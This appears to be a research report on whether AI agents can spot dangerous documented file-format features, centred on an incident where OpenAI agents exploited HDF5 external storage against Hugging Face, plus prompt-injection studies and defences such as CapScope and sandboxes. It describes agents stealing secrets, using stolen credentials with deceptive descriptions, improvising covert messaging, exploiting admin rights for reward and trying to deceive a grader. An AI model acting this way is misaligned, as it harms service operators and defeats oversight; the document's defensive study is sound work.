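Experiments with hostile files measure what agents do once an attack has reached them. An agent would do better if it could anticipate the attack. For example, it would read in the HDF5 documentation that a dataset's numbers can come from another file, work out the risk to a server that opens strangers' uploads, and check each upload's references before opening it. Müller and colleagues did the reading by hand for PDF, working through a 1,300-page standard. This skill would make an agent more dangerous as an attacker, but it would make the agent safer from attack only if the agent also used it to protect itself.

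### Recognition, precaution and transfer

The skill consists of three abilities, and an agent could have one without the others.

Recognition means noticing from a manual or standard that a feature gives a file's author some control over the program that reads the file. Manuals seldom present such features as risks. The manual for the contractor's report format, for example, would probably recommend external tables to keep reports small. To show recognition, an agent would have to pick out the feature from the manual and explain whose permissions the program would use. A correct answer about HDF5 would now be weak evidence of recognition, because the agent could have learned it from coverage of the Hugging Face incident.

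Precaution means acting on that knowledge before opening a file. The evidence of precaution is in an agent's tool calls, not in what it writes about security. An agent might open an unfamiliar file only in a program that can't reach anything valuable. When writing a service that accepts uploads, it might turn off external references in the parser. Heber (2026) recommends that services which inspect HDF5 files identify external references without accessing them. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, many of the agents' warnings came too late, after the hostile code had started to run.

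Transfer means applying the lesson to related features. Keras's developers blocked external storage, then had to deal with two other features that let an HDF5 file use data from another file. Heber recommends the same caution with external links, virtual dataset sources, and plugins that HDF5 loads at runtime. An agent would show transfer if it learned about one of these features and checked for the others before anyone mentioned them.

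### How the attacking agent came upon external storage

The strongest evidence that an agent can recognise a dangerous feature comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agent achieved its goal using a valid file and a documented feature, and a person or an AI had to recognise that these would work.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agent had built the file by 03:12 UTC on 11 July. It uploaded the file 83 minutes later, and within another three minutes Hugging Face's server had returned its own configuration. The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. They quote the agent's reasoning at the moment of success: "HDF5 external arbitrary file read confirmed."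 The word "confirmed" suggests that the agent was testing an idea it already had.

Neither chronology explains where the idea came from. There are three obvious possibilities, and each would be evidence of something different.

The agent may have worked out the danger from the HDF5 documentation, which would fully count as recognising danger in a specification. It may have read the public source code that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and seen that nothing checked for external references, which would be closer to an ordinary code review. Or it may already have known about the danger. The Keras advisory had been public since February, and by mid-June a page on Hugging Face, *HDF5 MFV PoC*, described files that demonstrated the problem with both external storage and external links. Someone had made the files for a disclosure to huntr, a programme that collects reports of vulnerabilities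 in model files.

Knowing about the Keras flaw would not make the attack trivial. That flaw affected people who loaded a stranger's model, whereas Hugging Face's service displayed rows of datasets. An agent that started from the Keras advisory would still have had to recognize that another program had the same weakness and would return the result. This is a modest form of transfer, from one program to another rather than from one feature to another.

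Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of the public evidence they left behind, reports that agents searched the web for CVEs related to their assigned tasks. Those searches don't establish that any agent looked up HDF5.

The number of attackers is also weak evidence of how common the ability is. About 700 agents took part, but METR traces the file read to one of them, which used the name 38148c. Another agent reproduced the technique and posted it on a message board the agents had improvised, and hundreds more then joined the attack. Copying a working technique takes much less insight than finding it. The discoverer was also an unusual model, a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release.

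The origin of the message board is better documented. OpenAI had given its isolated agents access to a store of software packages. One agent noticed that it could create folders there, made some test entries, and within seven hours had realised that folder names could carry messages to other agents. It found this new use for an ordinary function by trying things out, and needed only the permissions for installing packages. The HDF5 discovery may have begun the same way, in which case it would be evidence of skilled experimentation more than of reading.

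### A model that reads a standard on request

Liu and colleagues' study of office files gives clearer evidence of whether a model can recognize danger in a specification, because the model had the OOXML standard to work from. The model acted as a research assistant, not as attacker or victim, and proposed constructions in the standard that might mislead an AI system.

About a quarter of its proposals made an extractor return planted content, although most of the successful ones were duplicates. That rate is good for researchers who can test every proposal, since few people would volunteer to do the reading themselves, but it would be poor for an agent that interrupts its user with each suspicion.

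The study's researchers told the model what kind of danger to look for, and that danger was a misleading display, not a program using its own permissions to do what a file's author wants. An agent asked to build an upload service would have to notice the problem unprompted, while reading the manual for another purpose. Nobody knows how many dangerous constructions the model missed, because there is no complete list to compare with its proposals.

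### Security reviewers that became victims

*Friendly Fire*, an August 2026 brief from the research institute AI Now, reports an attack on agents that had been asked to check code for danger, a task where attacking skill should help if it carries over to defence. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf examined a use that vendors advertise, in which an agent assesses the security of an open-source project or third-party library. They planted instructions in the material under review, and the agent ran malicious code on the user's computer. The attack worked on popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI despite their existing safeguards.

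The agent failed to take precautions even though the user had identified the code as untrusted and the task was to look for threats. An agent summarising a project has less reason to be suspicious.

AI Now goes much further, concluding that nobody can fix these flaws in the model itself and that agents are unfit for safety-critical work. A demonstration without a success rate can't fully support those conclusions, and Gadgil and colleagues found large differences between models given the same hostile text. Better models can therefore lower the risk, although AI Now is right that a lower rate of successful attacks doesn't guarantee safety.

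eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a related demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN, which works on AI security. It showed that a clean GitHub repository could expose Claude Code to prompt injection, which could give an attacker remote control of the machine and access to its credentials. An agent that searches such a project for suspicious text may find none, so it also has to consider what the project will cause other software to do. Seeing the danger in an external reference requires the same reasoning, because the reference looks normal and the harm depends on what the reading program does with it.

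Both demonstrations used prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about documented features of file formats. An agent could be easy to mislead with text and still be good at spotting a dangerous reference, but it would have to keep control of its own actions long enough to use that ability.

### Agents that do what the manual tells them

To find danger in a manual, a reader has to think about what an attacker could do with each feature, but agents mostly read manuals to learn what to do next. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an attacker can exploit that habit.

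The agent in their study is the victim. It installs software for a user and has access to the command line, the user's files and the internet. The attacker can change only the project's documentation. Kao and colleagues collected 500 real README files, the introductory documents that explain how to install and use a project, and added instructions that would send private data to someone else. They varied three things:

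- the phrasing, from a direct order to a helpful suggestion, a team request or a company policy
- the location, from the README itself to a document several links away
- the level of detail, from an explicit command to an everyday request such as sharing a file

A commercially deployed agent sent the private data off the computer in up to 85 per cent of trials. The results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. Agents also followed links from the README and carried out instructions they found on the linked pages.

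People did no better. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions, although with a sample that small the true detection rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. Kao and colleagues also tried 12 rule-based detectors and six based on language models, but none detected the instructions reliably without raising too many false alarms. A genuine installation guide also tells the reader to download things, run things and change settings, so the wording of a malicious step differs little from that of a necessary one.

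The agents Kao and colleagues tested usually failed to distinguish malicious directions from legitimate ones, but this doesn't establish their broader conclusion that agents "cannot distinguish" them. Promptfoo's *Agent Document Instruction Injection* lists the eight models in the study, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All date from 2024 or 2025, so the 85 per cent figure is not an estimate for the agents people use now.

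Newer models may have improved unevenly. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted a plainly malicious request but usually accepted one that resembled ordinary project guidance, as dangerous documented features nearly always do.

### Why skill in attack need not become caution

Several obstacles make it harder for a model to apply what it learns about attacks to a specification it is reading, even though a person who learns to pick locks will probably look at their own front door differently.

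Training can reward agents for exploiting unintended shortcuts. OpenAI reviewed the models in the Hugging Face incident and found that they had learned during training to probe their surroundings for such shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored until it discovered that its browser had administrator rights, then used them to change the time. It received a reward for finishing the task. An agent that respected the site's limits would presumably have received nothing. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main attacking model.

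Agents can learn to exploit what a system permits, and in this case they did so without anyone intending to teach them. To learn caution, they would need separate rewards from tasks in which an agent does better by checking a file first. Such training is conceivable, but rewarding agents for getting past obstacles won't teach them caution as a by-product.

An attacker can also tolerate more failure than a defender, because one good guess after a hundred bad ones is enough, and the target's response shows which guess worked. Before the HDF5 read succeeded, the agents had spent much of a day trying to create Hugging Face accounts, asking for access to private datasets and being rejected as bots. A defender has to be right about every file and may get no signal after a mistake. Hugging Face's service, for example, displayed the stolen secrets as if they were ordinary rows.

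METR analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocuous description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

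The model could take part in a sophisticated intrusion but did not reliably recognise one when reading about it. Changing the prompts helped somewhat, and METR found no specific evidence that the model was covering for the attackers. Judging a transcript is also different from judging a file format.

The message board is a more encouraging example. Any agent could post there under any name, so the agents were potential victims of each other. For more than four days they accepted assignments from senders they couldn't verify. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so others could check who wrote them. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages.

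This was a real precaution, and no human suggested it. But the agents took it only after something went wrong, though the way the board worked had made the weakness obvious from the first message. At least one agent then appeared to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What ExploitGym measures

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the design and results of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It has 898 tasks derived from real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and V8, a JavaScript engine. In each task, the agent has to turn a vulnerability that somebody has already reported into a working attack, so its score doesn't show whether it can see danger in a specification.

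When the test's designers published their results in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 had solved 120 and GPT-5.4 had solved 54. The other combinations of model and agent had each solved fewer than 15. Later models have probably surpassed these scores. The scores measure an important skill, but as Willison points out, the test isn't about discovering vulnerabilities. The agent is told which software is dangerous and in what way, which it would have to recognize for itself when reading a specification.

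The test also gives agents no credit for correctly judging that a target can't be exploited. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, according to METR. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and the designers found that it often stopped early after judging a vulnerability unexploitable. On some tasks that judgement may well have been correct. A test of caution has to reward agents for correctly recognising when there is no danger, because most files that contain external references are harmless.

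The HDF5 file read shows the mismatch well. It may be the best example so far of an agent using a documented feature for an attack. It happened during an ExploitGym run but was not the solution to any ExploitGym task.

### A fair test

A fair test would use file formats invented for the purpose, so that no model could have read about their dangers in a security advisory. The testers would write a specification for each format, with the usual mix of useful features, and build a program that reads the format as specified. The specifications shouldn't include a chapter on security, since the agent could then read about the dangers instead of finding them itself.

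Some specifications should contain a feature that sounds dangerous but isn't, such as an external reference that the reading program confines to the folder delivered with the file. This would catch a model that has only learned to distrust the word "external". Experts also overestimate danger, as Kapner and colleagues did when they thought a file-search permission allowed more than it did.

To measure recognition, the testers would give some agents the specification and ask directly which features a hostile author could abuse. Other agents would get an ordinary job, such as designing a service that converts uploaded files to PDF. The difference between the two groups would show how much recognition depends on being asked.

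For precaution, the agent would receive files to process, with a decoy secret on the same computer.

| File | What it contains | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No external reference | Process it without comment |
| Harmless use | A reference to a table delivered with the report | Follow the reference and include the table |
| Hostile use | The same kind of reference, leading to the decoy secret | Leave the secret unread, process the rest and tell the user |
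| Related feature | A different feature that leads to the decoy secret | The same as for hostile use |

The files with harmless references and those with hostile ones should differ only in the location they name, so that the agent has to consider what the file's author is entitled to read. The testers would record file accesses on the computer and ignore the agent's account of what it did. They would also need to run the same files with a simple script in place of the model, because if the harness or the reading software blocks the hostile reference by itself, the result is not evidence that the model recognized the danger.

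The files with a related feature measure transfer only if some agents have first seen an example of the original danger and others haven't. If both groups do equally well, the agents who saw the example learned nothing from it that they couldn't already work out.

False alarms need as much attention as successes. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 files, ten of them hostile, and it catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless files. The user would receive about 209 alerts, only nine of them real, and most people would stop reading the warnings. The proportion of hostile files in everyday work is unknown and probably small, so a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless files should report the two error rates separately, not as a single accuracy figure.

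Testers should also count completed tasks, because an agent could avoid every attack by refusing to open anything. Engineers should take the test under the same time limit, because missing a danger that most professionals also miss is a different problem from missing an obvious one. Testers should keep the formats and scoring rules private. In the Hugging Face incident, agents read the published ExploitGym paper and put great effort into deceiving a scorer that they believed would check their transcripts.

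Finally, the same models should take the test as attackers. Each would get the specification in an isolated environment and try to make the reading program return the decoy secret. If a model finds the hostile use as an attacker but, as a defender, opens the same file without checking it, then it can recognize the danger but doesn't guard against it, and a better explanation of the format is unlikely to help. If it fails in both roles, it may not have understood the specification.

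## Defences and how far they have been tested

Until agents can pass a test like that, anyone who opens strangers' files needs defences that work even when the model misses the danger. Developers can put them in the software that reads a file, in the harness, around the agent, or at the point where a user gives approval. In most of these cases, the agent is the potential victim, but defences in file-reading software also protect services that contain no model, such as the one an agent attacked at Hugging Face.

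### Refusing external resources in the file reader

The HDF Group wants to give HDF5 an untrusted-file profile, a set of restrictions that a program would select before opening a stranger's file. Heber wants the profile to deny external resources by default whenever a file crosses a trust boundary. If the contractor's report format had such a profile, the printing service would return the report with a gap in place of the payroll table, even if the service's developers did not know that the format allows path declarations.

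Heber and Pourmal worked out the details of this profile in their August audit. The profile would also block plugins and limit how much memory, how many objects and how much decompressed data a file can require. An application that needs external files could allow them only from a folder or list of locations that its operator had approved, and it would log every access. Programs that load machine-learning models would block all external data.

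The audit proposes three other profiles. Two are for files from known sources and favour compatibility or speed, and the third is for forensic inspection. The first two would accept old files with ambiguous constructions, the forensic profile would warn about them, and the untrusted-file profile would reject them. A laboratory could therefore keep reading its archive while a public upload service rejected the same files.

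A service could instead inspect each file before opening it, but Heber and Pourmal warn that this check is only advisory unless the service ties the result to the file it then opens. Suppose the printing service checks the contractor's report on a shared drive and finds no path declarations. If the contractor replaces the report before the service opens it, the service will process an unchecked file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can also occur with an unchanged report if the location the report names leads somewhere harmless during the check and somewhere else afterwards.

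The audit recommends that the service keep the file open between the check and the use, because the handle (the operating system's reference to an open file) still leads to that file if someone puts another under the same name. If the service can't do that, it should verify that it has the same unchanged file. The audit also recommends that the software check every external location again at the moment of access, and refuse if anything has changed.

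Reading a reference and acting on it should also be separate steps. Heber and Pourmal want the HDF5 library to validate a file's structure first and open other files only after a separate decision to allow it. They mention a report, which they did not evaluate, that HDF5 opened an external file before it had finished validating the reference.

HDF5 doesn't yet have this profile. In issue 6618 on HDF5's public tracker, h5py's developers asked for a single control that acts before the library follows any external reference. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* describes the discussion as underway. By 27 August, the cutoff for the audit's evidence, the participants had proposed policies and programming interfaces but had not delivered a control.

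H5Policy, a prototype outside the library, can check a file against the four profiles, but it doesn't ensure that a program later opens the same file. Its licence also differs from HDF5's, so the maintainers can't simply copy its code into the library. The HDF Group's *H5Policy × SSP SIG integration* lists five security controls for which developers have measured how HDF5 2.2.0 handles test files. One concerns external links and another concerns the sources of virtual datasets, but none covers external raw storage, the feature used against Hugging Face. The developers also record crashes and unexpected results, so a control's inclusion on the list doesn't mean that HDF5 passed.

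Heber and Pourmal specify how to test the finished controls. Testers would need hostile files for every supported kind of external resource. Covering every kind matters because Keras's developers blocked one kind of reference and missed another. Testers would also have to try replacing a file after it is checked but before it is used. For the most serious problems, someone other than the person responsible for the repair would have to verify it.

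The PDF study by Müller and colleagues provides the best evidence that refusal works. Strict viewers such as Safari did well, and few public documents used the riskiest features. Nobody has published a similar count for HDF5, whose users may depend on external references far more.

For example, according to a programmer's note from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland, the main file from DECTRIS's Eiger X-ray detectors links to a companion file for values such as the detector's saturation level. People often leave out the companion file when they archive a dataset. PSI's software could work without those values, but it tried to follow the broken links and failed to open the dataset. The programmers fixed this by making the software treat an unreachable link as a missing value.

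A profile that denied external links could cause the same failure in other software, even when the companion file was present. This is a good reason to let applications allow references between files delivered together in a folder, and to have them handle a refused link without crashing. It is a weaker argument against denying external links by default, because a laboratory could turn them on for its own files. The HDF Group has asked users which external features they rely on, both in its post about the incident and in *Help shape HDF5 safety, security, and privacy*. The answers should help it estimate how much work a stricter default would cause.

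### Limiting tool calls in the harness

A harness can turn off features it doesn't need when it calls other software. In response to GitSpawn, Manifold recommends that vendors disable Git's helper settings on every background call, according to Expert Insights. The defence worked in grith's test and has few drawbacks beyond slower checks of large projects, but vendors have struggled to apply it to every call and every dangerous setting.

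Developers can also give the model narrower tools. A command line is the broadest tool an agent commonly has, because a single command can read private files, contact a server or install software. A tool that only reads files in one folder is much easier to control. But an agent with an unrestricted command line can use that instead, so a narrow tool helps only if developers also restrict the command line.

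Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, go further and attach authority to each action. Their system, CapScope, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent reads the content of any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code validates the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling on permissions for the whole task.
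3. When the main agent delegates part of the work to a sub-agent, the harness gives the sub-agent permissions for that part only, and never more than the ceiling allows.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it, and blocks the call if none of them covers it.

Formally, each permission is a pair Cap[e, φ], where e is the type of action (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a path lies inside a particular folder. A sub-agent may receive Cap[e, φ′] only if the ceiling contains some Cap[e, φ] for which

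φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every argument a.

A sub-agent's permission can be narrower than one in the ceiling but never wider. Text that an agent reads later can influence what the agent requests, but can't raise the ceiling.

For example, a user might ask an agent to repair a project whose tests are failing. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. A hostile test prints an official-looking instruction to change an ordinary source file. A single policy for the whole task has to allow such edits, because the repair needs them. CapScope allows only the sub-agent making the repair to edit source files, so the harness blocks the edit if the sub-agent running the tests attempts it.

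Bouras and colleagues compared four ways of authorising an agent's actions, using five small Python projects with one bug each. They planted an instruction to run a program in the project or write to a project file. Either action would be normal in other tasks but was unnecessary for fixing the bug. The instruction appeared in one of five places: a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a comment in the source code or the output of a test. They tested each combination of project, location and authorisation method three times, for a total of 300 runs.

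| Authorisation | Injected action carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions within the agent's tools | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy that blocks familiar dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

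The fixed policy made almost no difference because the injected actions didn't look dangerous. Writing a policy for the task helped, but most of the improvement came with CapScope's separate permissions. The model hadn't become more cautious. It still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness usually stopped it.

CapScope completed as many repairs as the task-specific policy and four fewer than the unrestricted agent. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out a permission that the repair needed. In two others, the sub-agent running the tests found the right edit, but the edit never reached the sub-agent that could make it. The other three runs repaired the bug but hit the time limit.

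Slower runs were the larger drawback. The mean time more than doubled, although five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised it. The median was 208 seconds. Agents often wasted time by repeating an action after a refusal. A user could end such a loop by rejecting the action, but the researchers had turned off human approval, so the experiment doesn't show how much time this would save.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues give two ways an attack can still succeed. A sub-agent may receive a wider permission than it needs, such as access to a whole folder when it only has to change one file. Hostile text can also influence how the main agent describes a subtask, leading it to grant a permission the attacker wants.

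The difference in attack success is large enough to be convincing for these projects, but the researchers tested only one model, qwen3.5-flash, and no large or long-running tasks. If the runs were independent, three successes in 75 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 11 per cent. Permissions would probably be harder to predict in large projects, which could lead to more blocked repairs and more temptation to grant too much.

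CapScope also leaves agents open to attacks through the software they run, because it checks the command an agent requests but not everything the command then does. An agent with permission to run tests could still trigger the hostile test code in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. If an agent may run a program that reads HDF5 files, CapScope doesn't control which other files the HDF5 library opens. Even ordinary search commands can read files outside the agent's assigned folder, so Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope needs a sandbox and does not by itself keep data confidential.

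### Reducing what an attack can reach

The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* recommends putting controls where the authority is. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The printing service doesn't need payroll files to print an outsider's report, so the company could run those jobs under an account that can't open the payroll folder. A path declaration pointing to a payroll file would then fail, even if the developers had never heard of the feature.

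After the Hugging Face incident, The HDF Group advised operators to isolate programs that process strangers' files from credentials and sensitive source code. A separate program could use the credentials to fetch an upload, then pass only the file to the program that processes it. This adds a component to maintain, but an attacker who tricked the processing program into reading other files would learn much less.

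Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant. The manager's agent can open the payroll folder because the manager sometimes asks about salaries. Under a more limited account, the agent could not answer those questions. A practical compromise is to use the limited account for tasks that involve outsiders' files, though someone has to decide in advance which tasks those are.

Sandboxes for coding agents differ in what they restrict. According to a survey by Pillar Security, an AI agent security company, Claude Code's sandbox confined both reading and writing to the current folder, while Cursor's confined only writing. Cursor blocked network access by default, while Claude Code routed it through a proxy, a program that can filter connections. If an agent can read the whole disk, preventing exfiltration depends heavily on the network block. Vendors change these limits between versions,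 so users have to check the current ones.

Isolation can be fast. One of the 14 sandbox products in the same survey uses containers and started in about 90 milliseconds. But containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker escape. Stronger designs put another layer between the agent and the host's kernel.

An agent limited to approved servers can still leak data through those servers, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak both did through servers that Microsoft had approved. A limit on the agent's own connections also does not cover requests from other programs, such as an editor that downloads a remote schema. Similarly, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that trusted tools outside coding agents' sandboxes acted on files that the agents had written inside the sandboxes.

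ScribTeX resisted attack in the LaTeX study, which is some evidence that isolation can work, though the site also relied on a restrictive setting. No comparable experiment has measured how often different sandboxes stop documented features from harming AI agents while letting the agents finish their work.

### Approvals that last too long

A trust prompt protects the user only if it appears before anything in the folder can run. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when Cursor ran a project's commands too early, they also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched it on. Moving the prompt earlier fixes the timing with little extra effort for the user, who still answers only one question.

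An approval can also be out of date. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent). If a colleague changes the project's settings to name a different program after the user has trusted the folder, the harness starts that program the next time the user opens the agent, without asking again. An attacker who has stolen a colleague's account could make the same change.

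These settings are part of the project's shared files, so they can arrive through an ordinary Git update, unlike the hostile Git settings in GitSpawn. Heber and Pourmal warn about the same underlying mistake in file checks, where the content changes between the check and the use, but here the gap can last for months.

Mindgard, a security company, reported the behaviour to the three vendors in February 2026, and all three declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on normal code review. OpenAI argued that the user had already trusted the project and that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Google said the behaviour was intended.

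Code review offers some protection, since many teams require a second person to approve every change. But a reviewer can easily miss one altered word among forty files, especially if they don't know that the word names a program to start. Someone may also have trusted the folder before the author of the change joined the project.

Mindgard proposes tying the approval to the content. When the user trusts a folder, the harness would fingerprint the settings files and any scripts they refer to, then compare fingerprints at the start of each session. If the fingerprints differed, it would show the user what changed and who changed it, and would not start the affected program without a new approval.

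Other products already do something similar. Cursor used to tie approval of an MCP server to its name, so an attacker could change the program under that name without new approval. Its developers released a fix within 13 days of a 2025 report. Visual Studio Code also asks for confirmation when an MCP server's settings change. Codex already calculates a fingerprint of its project settings, so OpenAI may have less to build than the other vendors.

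These examples answer the objection that the fix is impractical, but not the concern about fatigue. Mindgard expects most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week because project settings rarely change, but it provides no measurements. A large project with many contributors could produce more prompts. None of the vendors has published data on how often users would see a prompt or whether they would notice a malicious change. Participants in the study by Kao and colleagues missed every planted instruction, so showing users the change may not be enough.

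Mindgard's proposed check at the start of a session would miss settings that an agent changes during the session, as in Marzouk's attacks. Some MCP entries name a package without a fixed version, and Kapner and colleagues counted these. The check would also miss new code in such a package, because the entry itself would not change.

### Reassessing old features

Under Marzouk's "Secure for AI" principle, developers who design a product or add an agent to it should consider how an agent could misuse features that were reasonably safe when only people used them. This supplements existing security principles, which already require safe defaults and attention to hostile input.

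A team applying the principle to remote schemas would notice, before releasing an agent, that a stranger's text could now determine which address the editor contacts. The team could then restrict schema downloads to approved servers, or have the editor ask the user before contacting an address that the agent had written.

The principle gives developers a question to ask, but doesn't determine which of these fixes is better. Answering that question for a whole product can also take a lot of work. For an editor with 200 settings and an agent with ten tools, developers would have to consider 2,000 pairs, and Marzouk's attacks combine more than two steps. Developers can reduce the work by starting with features that read a file, fetch an address or run a program.

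Nobody has published a comparison of products developed with and without such a review. Training models to be more cautious could add protection, but a review also covers features that act before the model has made any decision.

### Which defences researchers have tested

In the table, "tested" means researchers have published a trial of the defence against that family of feature, whether or not the defence worked. "Proposed" means someone recommends the defence but has no published results, and "unknown" means the published work covered here contains neither a trial nor a recommendation. Many of the tests involved ordinary software without an agent. "Secure for AI" has no column because it is a way to choose among the other defences, and it remains a proposal for every family.

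| Feature family | File reader or tool | Harness | Isolation and network limits | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path declarations | Tested in PDF viewers, where blocking worked; proposed for HDF5 | Unknown | Proposed | Unknown |
| Includes | Tested in LaTeX previewers; a restricted version of TeX resisted attack | Unknown | Tested in LaTeX previewers; isolation and a restrictive setting worked together | Unknown |
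| Macros and templates | Tested in office software; attackers could bypass many signature checks | Unknown | Unknown | Tested in OpenOffice; attackers could avoid the warning |
| Other external references | Tested in Copilot; researchers bypassed the filters | Unknown | Tested in Copilot; approved servers forwarded the data | Proposed |
| Helper settings | Tested in Git; the 2022 option missed ordinary repositories | Tested; turning off the helper on the Git call worked | Tested; some helpers ran outside the sandbox | Tested; some helpers ran before the prompt |
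| Instruction files | Unknown | Tested with CapScope; 3 of 15 attacks through AGENTS.md succeeded | Unknown | Unknown |
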